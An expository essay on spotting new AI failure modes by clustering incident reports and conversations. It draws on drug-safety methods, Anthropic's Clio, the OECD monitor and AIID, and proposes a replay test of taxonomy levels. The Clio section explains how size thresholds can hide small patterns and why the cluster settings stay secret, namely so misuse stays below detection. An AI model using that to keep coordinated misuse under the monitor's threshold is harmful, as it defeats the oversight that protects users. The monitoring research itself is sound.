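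Researchers have kept clustering reports of suspected drug reactions. Norén, Meldau and Chandler (2021), in *Consensus clustering for case series identification and adverse event profiles in pharmacovigilance*, described vigiGroup, a program that groups reports of similar suspected reactions. *Drug‐Induced Raynaud's Phenomenon and Underlying Mechanism* clustered the symptoms that people reported alongside Raynaud's, a condition in which fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. The idea was that drugs causing it in different ways might produce different accompanying symptoms. Clusters of AI incident reports might likewise give a first hint of an unknown cause.

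### Clio and conversations with AI

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic used to cluster conversations with its Claude models, following the six steps above. One Claude model answers a question about each conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names. K-means groups the answers, and a stronger Claude model titles each cluster. It reads 50 answers from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it so that it can write a title specific to that cluster. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each level of the hierarchy, for example from 1,000 to 100 and then 10. The team estimated the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

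To protect privacy, Clio normally drops clusters that contain too few conversations or come from too few accounts, and a model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10 percent of the raw conversations contained private information. The share fell to 1.5 percent after the first summary, and the test found none in the final cluster summaries.

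Clio's accuracy tests are encouraging but give little evidence about whether it would catch new failures. The team had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 broad topics. Clio grouped them into small clusters of its own, then assigned each cluster to one of the team's 20 topics. It put 94 percent of conversations under the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a set about harmful subjects, with 18 topics, it got 84 percent right. The topics averaged around a thousand conversations each, so the test doesn't show whether Clio would separate a group of ten. Clio also didn't have to discover a topic missing from the list.

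Most of the top-level categories Clio created were sensible, but some mixed unrelated subjects. For example, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". In a manual check of real conversations, about 3 percent of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there. Among clusters of conversations flagged as possibly harmful, 4 percent had inaccurate titles, usually because they described the harm too generally. An analyst who reads only titles could miss such a cluster.

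Clio found misuse that Anthropic's other safeguards had missed. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time cannot detect this kind of pattern, however fine its categories are.

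Tamkin and colleagues also used clusters to check the classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. If the rating was high but the share was low, the classifiers were probably missing concerning conversations. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31 percent of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The researchers also found false alarms, including requests for help with résumés and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

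These cases all involve kinds of misuse that Anthropic's policies already covered, so they are better evidence that Clio can find overlooked cases than that it can find a novel failure mode. The team came closest to searching for unknown failures in October 2024, when Anthropic released a Claude model that could operate a computer. Staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. They used the results to refine safety measures and act against some accounts, but the published write-up doesn't describe any unforeseen failure found this way.

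Analysts usually ask Clio what the user requested, which also limits what it can find. If the system gave a wrong answer to an ordinary request, the summary would show little sign of it. Because summaries can't include names, a confusion between two similarly named products would be even harder to recognize. Analysts can change the question, and to search for failures they would have to ask what the system did.

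### Clusters of AI incidents

*Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) clustered 3,494 incidents from the OECD's monitor, dated January 2014 to October 2024. It compared four clustering methods to identify which groups depended on the algorithm. Six themes appeared consistently: autonomous vehicles, facial recognition, deepfakes, ChatGPT and other generative AI, social media platforms, and algorithmic bias. Agreement between methods was 84 to 89 percent for autonomous vehicles but only 66 to 68 percent for facial recognition.

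Most of these themes are technologies or places where people use them. Grouping by vocabulary naturally produces such themes, because news stories about self-driving cars share many words whatever caused the crashes. A cluster called "ChatGPT" would contain both the pharmacy and travel assistants, but also nearly every other chatbot failure.

The study also found that the language used to describe incidents changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Words such as "hallucination" and "jailbreak" became more prominent, and terms for facial recognition and vehicles became less prominent. Text analysis can detect such a shift without anyone revising a taxonomy. But the study analyzed the whole decade at once, so it doesn't show how early someone monitoring the reports monthly would have noticed the change.

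Before analyzing word counts, the study removed every word that appeared in fewer than ten incidents. This is a common way to reduce noise, but it would have delayed such a discovery, because it would remove the name of a new kind of attack until ten incidents had mentioned it.

The AI Incident Database has also clustered its own news reports, mainly to study how journalists cover AI incidents. It used embeddings and density-based clustering, which looks for places where many reports lie close together. Unlike k-means, this kind of clustering can leave an unusual report outside every group. Someone then has to read the leftover reports, as with a catch-all category.

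### How the choice of coarseness returns

Chandler and colleagues found 4,116 clusters and Ward and colleagues found four, although both teams used the same family of methods on reports about the same vaccines. Ward's Danish dataset was much smaller and contained only serious reports, but the clustering settings also mattered. Requiring reports to be grouped together in 90 of 100 runs separates any report whose grouping is uncertain, which helps explain the thousands of tiny clusters.

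Ward and colleagues had to trade the number of clusters against the number of terms. With m clusters and t terms, their method needs a minimum number of reports:

reports needed = m × t + m − 1

The team tried up to 20 clusters using the 48 most frequent terms and chose four using a statistical criterion that penalizes complexity. They then added more terms, ending with 192. Four clusters with 192 terms need at least 771 reports. Five would have needed 964, one more than the team had. The team left out the other 952 terms, and three-quarters of all terms appeared in five reports or fewer. The team warns that it may have missed small clusters of rare terms, where a new problem would probably begin.

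Some systems use a similarity cut-off instead of a fixed number of clusters. *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) tested a program that collects Preferred Terms close in meaning to a medical topic, and compared the results with 104 lists that FDA experts had made by hand.

| Similarity cut-off | Share of the experts' terms found | Share of collected terms on the experts' list |
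|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 3% |
| 0.60 | 84% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 42% | 49% |
| 0.90 | 9% | 86% |

Raising the cut-off makes groups narrower, which reduces the risk of dilution but increases the risk of fragmentation. The cut-off that best balanced these risks ranged from 0.55 for cancers to 0.85 for palpitations. A single cut-off for a whole database would therefore be too loose for some topics and too strict for others, much as a single level of MedDRA is.

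The language model's instructions also affect how coarse the categories are. Clio prompts its model to write specific titles and to slightly favor categories that clearly describe harmful behavior. Prompting for a few simple themes instead could produce a much coarser hierarchy from the same conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also note that several clusters may describe the same behavior, so clustering by meaning reduces fragmentation but doesn't eliminate it.

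Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the dataset but keeps the values secret. Publishing them could help people work out how much coordinated misuse they could attempt before it formed its own cluster. Outsiders therefore can't tell how small a pattern Clio could separate.

### How a minimum size can hide a new failure

A privacy threshold makes it harder to find a good number of clusters. Suppose an analyst groups 100,000 conversations with system X, 12 of which contain the product mix-up. The analyst drops any cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, an example threshold from *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which evaluates Clio's privacy protections. The table assumes that clusters are close to the average size and that the 12 mix-ups stay together. With 10,000 clusters, the average is 10 conversations, so the cluster containing the mix-ups is slightly larger than average.

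| Clusters | Average conversations in each | Mix-ups as a share of their cluster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.2% | Diluted |
| 1,000 | 100 | 12% | Kept, but the title describes other conversations |
| 10,000 | 10 | Nearly all | Removed for privacy |

No setting in the table would make the mix-ups visible. With 1,000 clusters, about six of the 50 summaries the model reads to choose a title would be mix-ups. Clio's prompt instructs the model to choose a title that fits most of the summaries, so the title would describe the other 44. With 10,000 clusters, the mix-ups would make up most of one cluster, but the privacy rule would delete that cluster.

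The delay can be long even if a failure spreads quickly. If system X produces three mix-ups in the first month and the number doubles each month, the running total passes 50 in the fifth month. An analyst who samples one conversation in ten would wait until the eighth month, when the total passes 500. But the information component can produce a flag from three reports if the expected count is low enough.

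Requiring each cluster to include a minimum number of accounts can also hide new failures. Even if a coding agent repeated the same fault 200 times for one company, the rule would remove the cluster. The rule protects privacy, because a cluster drawn from a single small business could reveal what that business was doing. But the first cases of a new failure are few and may come from one customer, so the rule could remove them too.

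When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it turns off the size thresholds and the privacy audit. A small number of authorized employees can see the results and trace them to accounts. Outside researchers who received only the privacy-filtered clusters would not have this option. Public incident databases have less need for a minimum cluster size, since many of their reports are already published news.

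Clustering is unsuitable for single events even without the minimum. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as one example of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

### Using clusters and fixed categories together

Fixed categories remain better for measuring trends. The MIT AI Risk Repository argues that a consistent format makes it easier to compare reports from different sources and explain trends to policymakers. If a database regroups its reports every month, a group may grow only because its boundary has moved. Two organizations that cluster their own reports will also get groups that don't match.

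Laws also need fixed categories. A company has to know whether an event is reportable when it happens, and clusters form only after many reports have arrived, which is too late for that decision.

Clusters can become fixed categories themselves. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups reports into 14 thematic clusters and tracks each cluster's share of coverage. Keeping the same 14 makes the trends comparable, but a report on an unfamiliar failure then has to go into an existing cluster or be left unclustered. Shares can also mislead, because a cluster's share can fall while its number of reports rises. For example, a cluster that grows from 100 of 1,000 reports to 150 of 3,000 drops from 10% to 5% of coverage.

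Several systems already combine the two approaches. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor relies on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event, so that fifty stories about one accident don't count as fifty accidents. The monitor then describes the events with fixed labels.

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes something similar for the AI Incident Database, where experts have had to match new reports to incidents by hand. Its program searches for the stored incident closest in meaning to each new report. Reviewers could start with reports that resemble no stored incident, although an unusual writing style could also make a report look unfamiliar.

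Clusters can also suggest new categories. In 2010, MedDRA had 84 Standardised MedDRA Queries, which left some important safety topics uncovered. In *Exploitation of semantic methods to cluster pharmacovigilance terms*, Dupuch, Dupuch and colleagues (2014) built a program that groups related terms and offers the lists to experts, who decide what to keep. The researchers preferred overlapping groups because one term may be relevant to several topics. The automatic groups often matched only parts of the experts' existing lists, so the researchers present the method as an aid to experts, not a substitute.

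Once experts accept a cluster, they can write a definition that people can apply without the original algorithm. Chandler and colleagues reduced their four HPV clusters to a rule that required headache and dizziness, with either fatigue or fainting. Ward and colleagues applied the rule to the Danish reports and found the combination in 417 of 963. Both teams could therefore count the same combination of symptoms, even though Ward and colleagues' own clusters had different boundaries.

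## How should an AI incident database choose and test its levels?

Fragmentation and dilution affect AI incidents as they do drug reports, but the level that works best in a drug database may be wrong for an AI database. At least six differences between the two settings affect the choice, and they don't all favor the same level.

### Which drug-safety findings carry over?

AI incident databases are far smaller than the World Health Organization's collection of almost 40 million drug reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in October 2025. It found 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles over more than ten years, with none in 57 percent of the months. Such small counts are a reason to analyze incidents in broader categories.

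AI products also change faster than medicines. Half of the medicines in the *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* went about two years before the first change to their official product information, while an AI developer may update a model within weeks. If analysts count each version as a separate product, every version has few reports, which again favors broader event categories. The borrowing method that Haguinet and colleagues tested achieved most of its earlier detection on reactions with five or fewer reports at the first alert, and an AI product may never receive more than that. Pooling all versions gives larger counts but mixes a fault from the latest update with years of older complaints. Analysts need to know the version to try both approaches, but neither AIID nor the AIAAIC repository had a field for it when Agarwal and Nene compared them.

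The comparison group is also less suitable for AI incidents. The European Medicines Agency assumes that reports on other medicines cover a diverse selection of products, most of which don't cause the event in question. Many AI products run on the same few models and can share a fault, which raises the expected count. Other comparisons are trivial, since any chatbot will have a higher share of false-information reports than a database made up mostly of car crashes. Comparing chatbots only with other chatbots avoids this but leaves fewer reports. The agency says that analyzing subgroups separately improved detection in large international databases but may not do so in small ones. An AI database that compares products within one technology therefore needs broader event categories to make up for the smaller number of reports.

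Most AI incident databases rely on journalists' choices about which incidents to cover. California offers a rare check on this, because companies that test autonomous vehicles on its public roads must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with AIID's incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to 0.20 at most, which was still not statistically significant. Part of the mismatch may arise because AIID also covers vehicles outside California. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms. In a broad category, the dramatic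 events would dominate the count. This bias is a reason to use narrower categories, which at least count heavily covered topics separately from related ones.

Duplicates can make up most of a search result. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and articles that described no particular case, three cases remained. Duplicates distort small categories most, which is a reason to use broader categories for analysis.

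Removing duplicates is a better remedy. The program in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* put the correct AIID incident among its top three suggestions for 98 percent of test reports. But every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the result doesn't show how often the program would attach a report of a new incident to an old one.

Finally, people who report AI incidents know less about causes than doctors who report drug side effects. A doctor can often confirm liver damage with a blood test and list the drugs the patient took, but a chatbot's user usually sees only a wrong answer. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* points out that even developers may lack the facts, for example when a customer has modified the system. This favors broad categories for causes and narrow ones for observable facts, such as what the user asked and what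 the system did.

Most of these differences are reasons for a public AI database to analyze incidents at a broader level than the Preferred Terms that drug regulators use. Only the last one is a reason to record less detail, and only about causes.

### Public databases and developers' logs

A developer that monitors its own product has a different problem from a public database. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), developers run automatic filters and safety classifiers on their systems' inputs and outputs, while public databases depend on news reports and submissions.

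Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 12 million conversations in 2025 in which they sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and that the chatbot gave an undesirable response in about 4 million of them. These figures are rough because the team applied data from OpenAI to the whole industry. Their search of AIID for the same year found only 12 matching entries.

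With millions of conversations, a developer has much less reason to worry about fragmentation. A fault that affected one in 10,000 of those 12 million conversations would appear 1,200 times in a year, enough to fill dozens of narrow categories. The developer also knows the total number of conversations, so it can calculate a failure rate without comparing its product with others. The rate can fall even as the number of failures rises. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that undesirable responses rose by a factor of 1.7 from 2024 to 2025 while the relevant conversations tripled, so the rate per conversation fell by almost half.

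False alarms are the bigger problem for developers, because even trivial differences become statistically significant in very large samples. Developers can therefore search narrow categories, but they should also require a minimum effect size.

Automatic monitoring still misses failures that nobody designed it to catch. In *Evaluation Blindness*, 19 of 36 public AI incidents triggered no monitoring alert, and people discovered them through audits, manual reviews or complaints. All four infrastructure failures triggered alerts, and their median time to detection was two hours. None of the five failures in how developers evaluated their systems triggered an alert, and their median time to detection was 30 days. The sample is small and includes only incidents that became public, so the true share of failures that trigger no alert could be quite different.

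A public database has too few incidents for fine-grained statistics, but few enough for a person to read. AIID added 148 from May to July 2026, or about 50 a month. One editor could read them all with a new failure in mind, then use statistical searches to catch anything they forgot or missed. The OECD's monitor has almost 19,000 entries, so it depends more on counting.

### Setting up the levels

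First, an incident database should keep the original text of every report, because editors can't foresee which details will matter. Direct evidence comes from drug safety, where companies found the suicidal events filed under "emotional lability" by searching doctors' own words. AIID's data also support this, since the matching program's success rate fell from 98 to 77 percent when it had only the reports' titles. The main objection is that full reports may contain private or copyrighted material. A database can restrict access to the text instead of deleting it, but outside researchers then have to rely on the editors' labels.

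Editors should then record the harm, the cause and the context of each incident on separate axes. Context includes the product, its version, and whether the system took an action or only produced text. Agarwal and Nene propose a record with 30 fields, including the cause, the severity and eight types of harm. For causes, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) assigns two incidents to different failure modes if preventing one would not prevent the other. It also recommends naming the concrete defect rather than using a vague label such as "reasoning failure". Under this rule, the pharmacy assistant and travel assistant incidents share a failure mode if one change to how the assistants match product names would have prevented both.

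Editors often don't know what would have prevented an incident. They can mark a cause as "potential", as annotators using the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy do, or leave the field empty. Some of the evidence for separate axes comes from AI incidents. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues found far more gaps in their list of failures than in their list of harms, but that doesn't show that separate axes would reveal a new failure sooner.

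Coders will not be able to tell some labels apart. Two coders can find these labels by independently labeling the same sample and listing the pairs they most often confuse. Analysts should count the confused labels together but leave the stored labels unchanged. If coders choose at random between two labels of equal size, counting them together doubles both the reports of a failure (s) and the total (T), so the failure stands out 41 percent more by the s/√T rule. The recommendation to count them together rests on this arithmetic and on an analogy with the European Medicines Agency's advice on near-synonyms. Somebody should read the disputed reports first, because coders may disagree when an incident is new, and merging the labels would hide that clue.

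Analysts should also search at more than one level and correct for the extra tests, as a tree-based scan does. A rough calculation can suggest where to start. Under the information component (IC) formula, five more reports about a product than expected are enough for a flag if the expected count is about three, but not if it is four. The expected count is three in a category of 60 incidents for a product with 5 percent of all incidents, and in a category of 300 for a product with 1 percent.

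| Product's share of incidents | Largest category in which five extra reports produce a flag | Equal categories in a database of 1,600 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | about 27 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 5 |

A public database of AIID's size could therefore start with about 25 or 30 categories of similar size and add a broader level above them. The size of each category matters more than the number of categories. MIT's 23 subdomains are close to the right number, but a database using them would need to split the oversized "Lack of capability or robustness" and merge its four tiny neighbors. These figures are only a first guess to check against real data, because they depend on all five reports getting the same label and don't include the correction for multiple tests.

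The evidence for using several levels comes from drugs and vaccines, and the gains there were modest. Haguinet and colleagues checked whether their gain came only from a looser threshold. They tightened the threshold for similarity-weighted borrowing until its precision roughly matched that of an ordinary search. The borrowing method then raised slightly fewer alerts by the end of 2019 (6,013 against 6,112) but still had slightly higher sensitivity over the whole period (51.4 against 50.1 percent). At the usual threshold, it found 26.0 percent of the reference reactions with no more than three reports, more than twice the ordinary search's share. The team ran these checks after seeing its main results, so the checks need repeating on other data. The main objection to searching several levels is the time it takes to review more flags.

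No search will catch everything, so people should read the most severe cases and everything in the catch-all category. In drug safety, about half of past signals rested on clinical reading of reports, which strongly supports this step. The evidence from AI is weaker. Abraham and colleagues read AIID's reports on autonomous vehicles, without consulting the mandatory crash records, and identified three events that changed the level of risk in California, including Cruise's arrival in 2022 and the incident that led to its departure in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, so this is weak evidence that readers would recognize something unfamiliar. Manual reading also depends on the reviewer, and one who is tired or newly hired may miss what another would see.

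Finally, the database should keep every version of the taxonomy, with dates, and store old labels beside new ones. Editors can then apply a new category to old reports and avoid a false surge like that of the BQ variants in New York. The main risk of recoding is that, if analysts replace the old labels, later readers may think the database could have detected a failure while its reports were still scattered under other names.

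### What detailed coding costs

Coders agree less often on narrow categories than on broad ones. Three medical studies measured this with chance-corrected scores. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* covered incident types, *Getting the whole story* covered problems that patients reported, and *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* covered root causes.

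| What two coders classified | Broad level | Narrow level |
|---|---|---|
| Incident types, in 40 investigations | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Problems, in 108 patient reports | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Root causes, in hospital event reports | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The second study used a different statistic from the other two, so the figures can be compared within each row but not between rows. Agreement falls by 0.07 to 0.14 from broad to narrow categories, which is noticeable but not disastrous. All the coders were researchers who had practiced or studied the scheme, and members of the public would probably do worse. In the study of root causes, agreement on how many causes an event had was only 0.45, lower than agreement on the kinds of causes. Similar disagreement is likely in an AI database that lets editors record several causes.

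A narrow category can be better for detecting a new failure even if coders make more errors at that level. Suppose they put 70 percent of the failure's reports in the right broad category but only 55 percent in the right narrow one. By the s/√T rule, the narrow category is still better for detection if it holds less than about 62 percent as many reports as the broad one, and most narrow categories are much smaller than that. The calculation changes if the failure belongs in several narrow categories, because its reports are then already split and coding errors scatter them further.

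Detailed forms can also stop people from reporting. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 77.4 percent of hospital staff had filed no incident report in the past year, and 30.3 percent said long and complex forms discouraged them. Slightly more, 31.3 percent, blamed a lack of feedback. The review *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* describes focus groups with 52 staff at an English mental health provider, in which time was the biggest barrier. *Implementation of a novel TRIZ-based model*, from Taiwan, also found that the amount of required information put staff off. It describes another reporting system that cut its form from three pages to one, but notes that faster reporting seems to make the information less reliable.

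These studies mostly record the reasons people gave. They don't compare forms that differ only in their number of fields, so they can't show how many reports each extra question would prevent. They also don't cover AI. The problem would matter most for databases that accept reports from the public or companies, and less for those whose editors work from news articles.

A database can avoid much of this conflict by having staff, not reporters, choose the categories. *Major sources of critical incidents in intensive care* describes a hospital unit that introduced a one-page form in 2002. Most of the page was free space for a description, and reporters weren't asked to classify the incident or judge its severity. People reporting AI incidents could similarly describe what the person wanted, what the system did, and which product and version it was. Editors or a language model could fill in the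 other fields later. The database would then have to pay for this coding.

### A test on past reports

A database can use its own past reports to test whether a particular level works. The European Medicines Agency's similar advice on drug monitoring rests partly on a large replay of old reports. In *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015) applied 15 detection rules, month by month, to reports on 220 products in seven databases and found that no rule was better than all the others.

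Such a test requires the date when each problem became known. Otherwise, a method gets credit for confirming what everyone already knew. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, built a dated list from US label changes such as new warnings. The recent European dataset is much larger, drawing on 17,763 versions of official product information, the oldest from 1995. Its list for medicines still on the market has 110,823 drug-event pairs. Of these, 28,289 were added to the product information after approval, so they can be used to test whether a method anticipates discoveries.

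When the researchers checked the language model's work by hand, it was 95.1 percent accurate, and most errors were omissions. Where a MedDRA term in the dataset has several parents, the program keeps only the last one it loads, which is usually not the primary one. This flaw affects comparisons between levels, so anyone comparing broad and narrow searches with this dataset should rebuild the upper levels from MedDRA itself.

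No one appears to have published a test of this kind on AI incidents. The closest is the comparison with California's crash records, which examined whether AIID's counts follow a known trend but didn't compare levels of categories. The framework by Mengesha and colleagues tracks harms an analyst has already defined, and they state that it will not identify new mechanisms.

AIID could run such a test now, because it publishes dated copies of its whole database. The procedure would have six steps:

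1. Freeze the taxonomy at a past date, such as January 2022, and fix the broad, middle and narrow levels before looking at later reports.
2. List failure types that had no category at that date but that experts recognized later, such as invented court citations. Give each a recognition date from an outside source, such as the first official warning.
3. Label the later reports using only the frozen categories.
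4. Replay the reports month by month, in the order in which they entered the database.
5. Adjust the threshold at each level until all levels require the same number of hours of review.
6. Compare how early each level flagged the failures, how many it found before their recognition dates, and how many false alarms it raised per reviewer-hour.

The second step would fill a gap in the drug-safety comparisons, which tested only reactions that already had a term. The third step is hard to do fairly because a language model trained on 2023 data that describes invented citations can't label a report as if it were still 2022. Using an older model would help, as would using coders who don't know the purpose of the test.

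The order of the reports in the fourth step also matters. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an autonomous-vehicle incident and its report. Replaying the reports by event date would give the analyst information almost six months, on average, before it was available.

The table shows how the results might look for 20 failure types. All the figures are invented. Reviewers spend 40 hours on each level and five minutes on each report, so they read 480 reports per level. A flag contains 4 reports at the narrow level, 12 at the middle level and 60 at the broad level.

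| Level | Flags reviewed | Failures found | Median time before recognition | False alarms per reviewer-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 120 | 6 | 2 months | 2.9 |
| Middle | 40 | 9 | 4 months | 0.8 |
| Broad | 8 | 3 | 1 month | 0.1 |

The broad level has the fewest false alarms per hour, but only because reviewers spend five hours on each flag. It also finds the fewest failures, so the false alarm rate is useful only alongside the number of failures found. A flag should count as a success only if a reviewer who reads its reports can describe the new failure. Otherwise, a flag in a broad category could count as a success even if nobody would have understood it.

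Twenty failures are too few to distinguish between levels that perform similarly. Suppose the middle level found the same six failures as the narrow level and three more. If the two levels were equally good, chance would produce a split as one-sided as three to none a quarter of the time. For the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent threshold, the middle level would need to find six failures that the narrow level missed, and miss none that the narrow level found. Databases could pool their lists of failures to get a larger sample, although press coverage of the same events would make their results less independent.

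As with the drug-safety reference sets, some apparent false alarms may be failures that nobody has recognized yet, so reviewers should record plausible flags and check them again a few years later.

The best level will change as a database grows. AIID roughly doubled in size between September 2024 and July 2026. A category with too few reports to trigger a flag in the first year may have enough by the third, so a database's maintainers should repeat the test from time to time.
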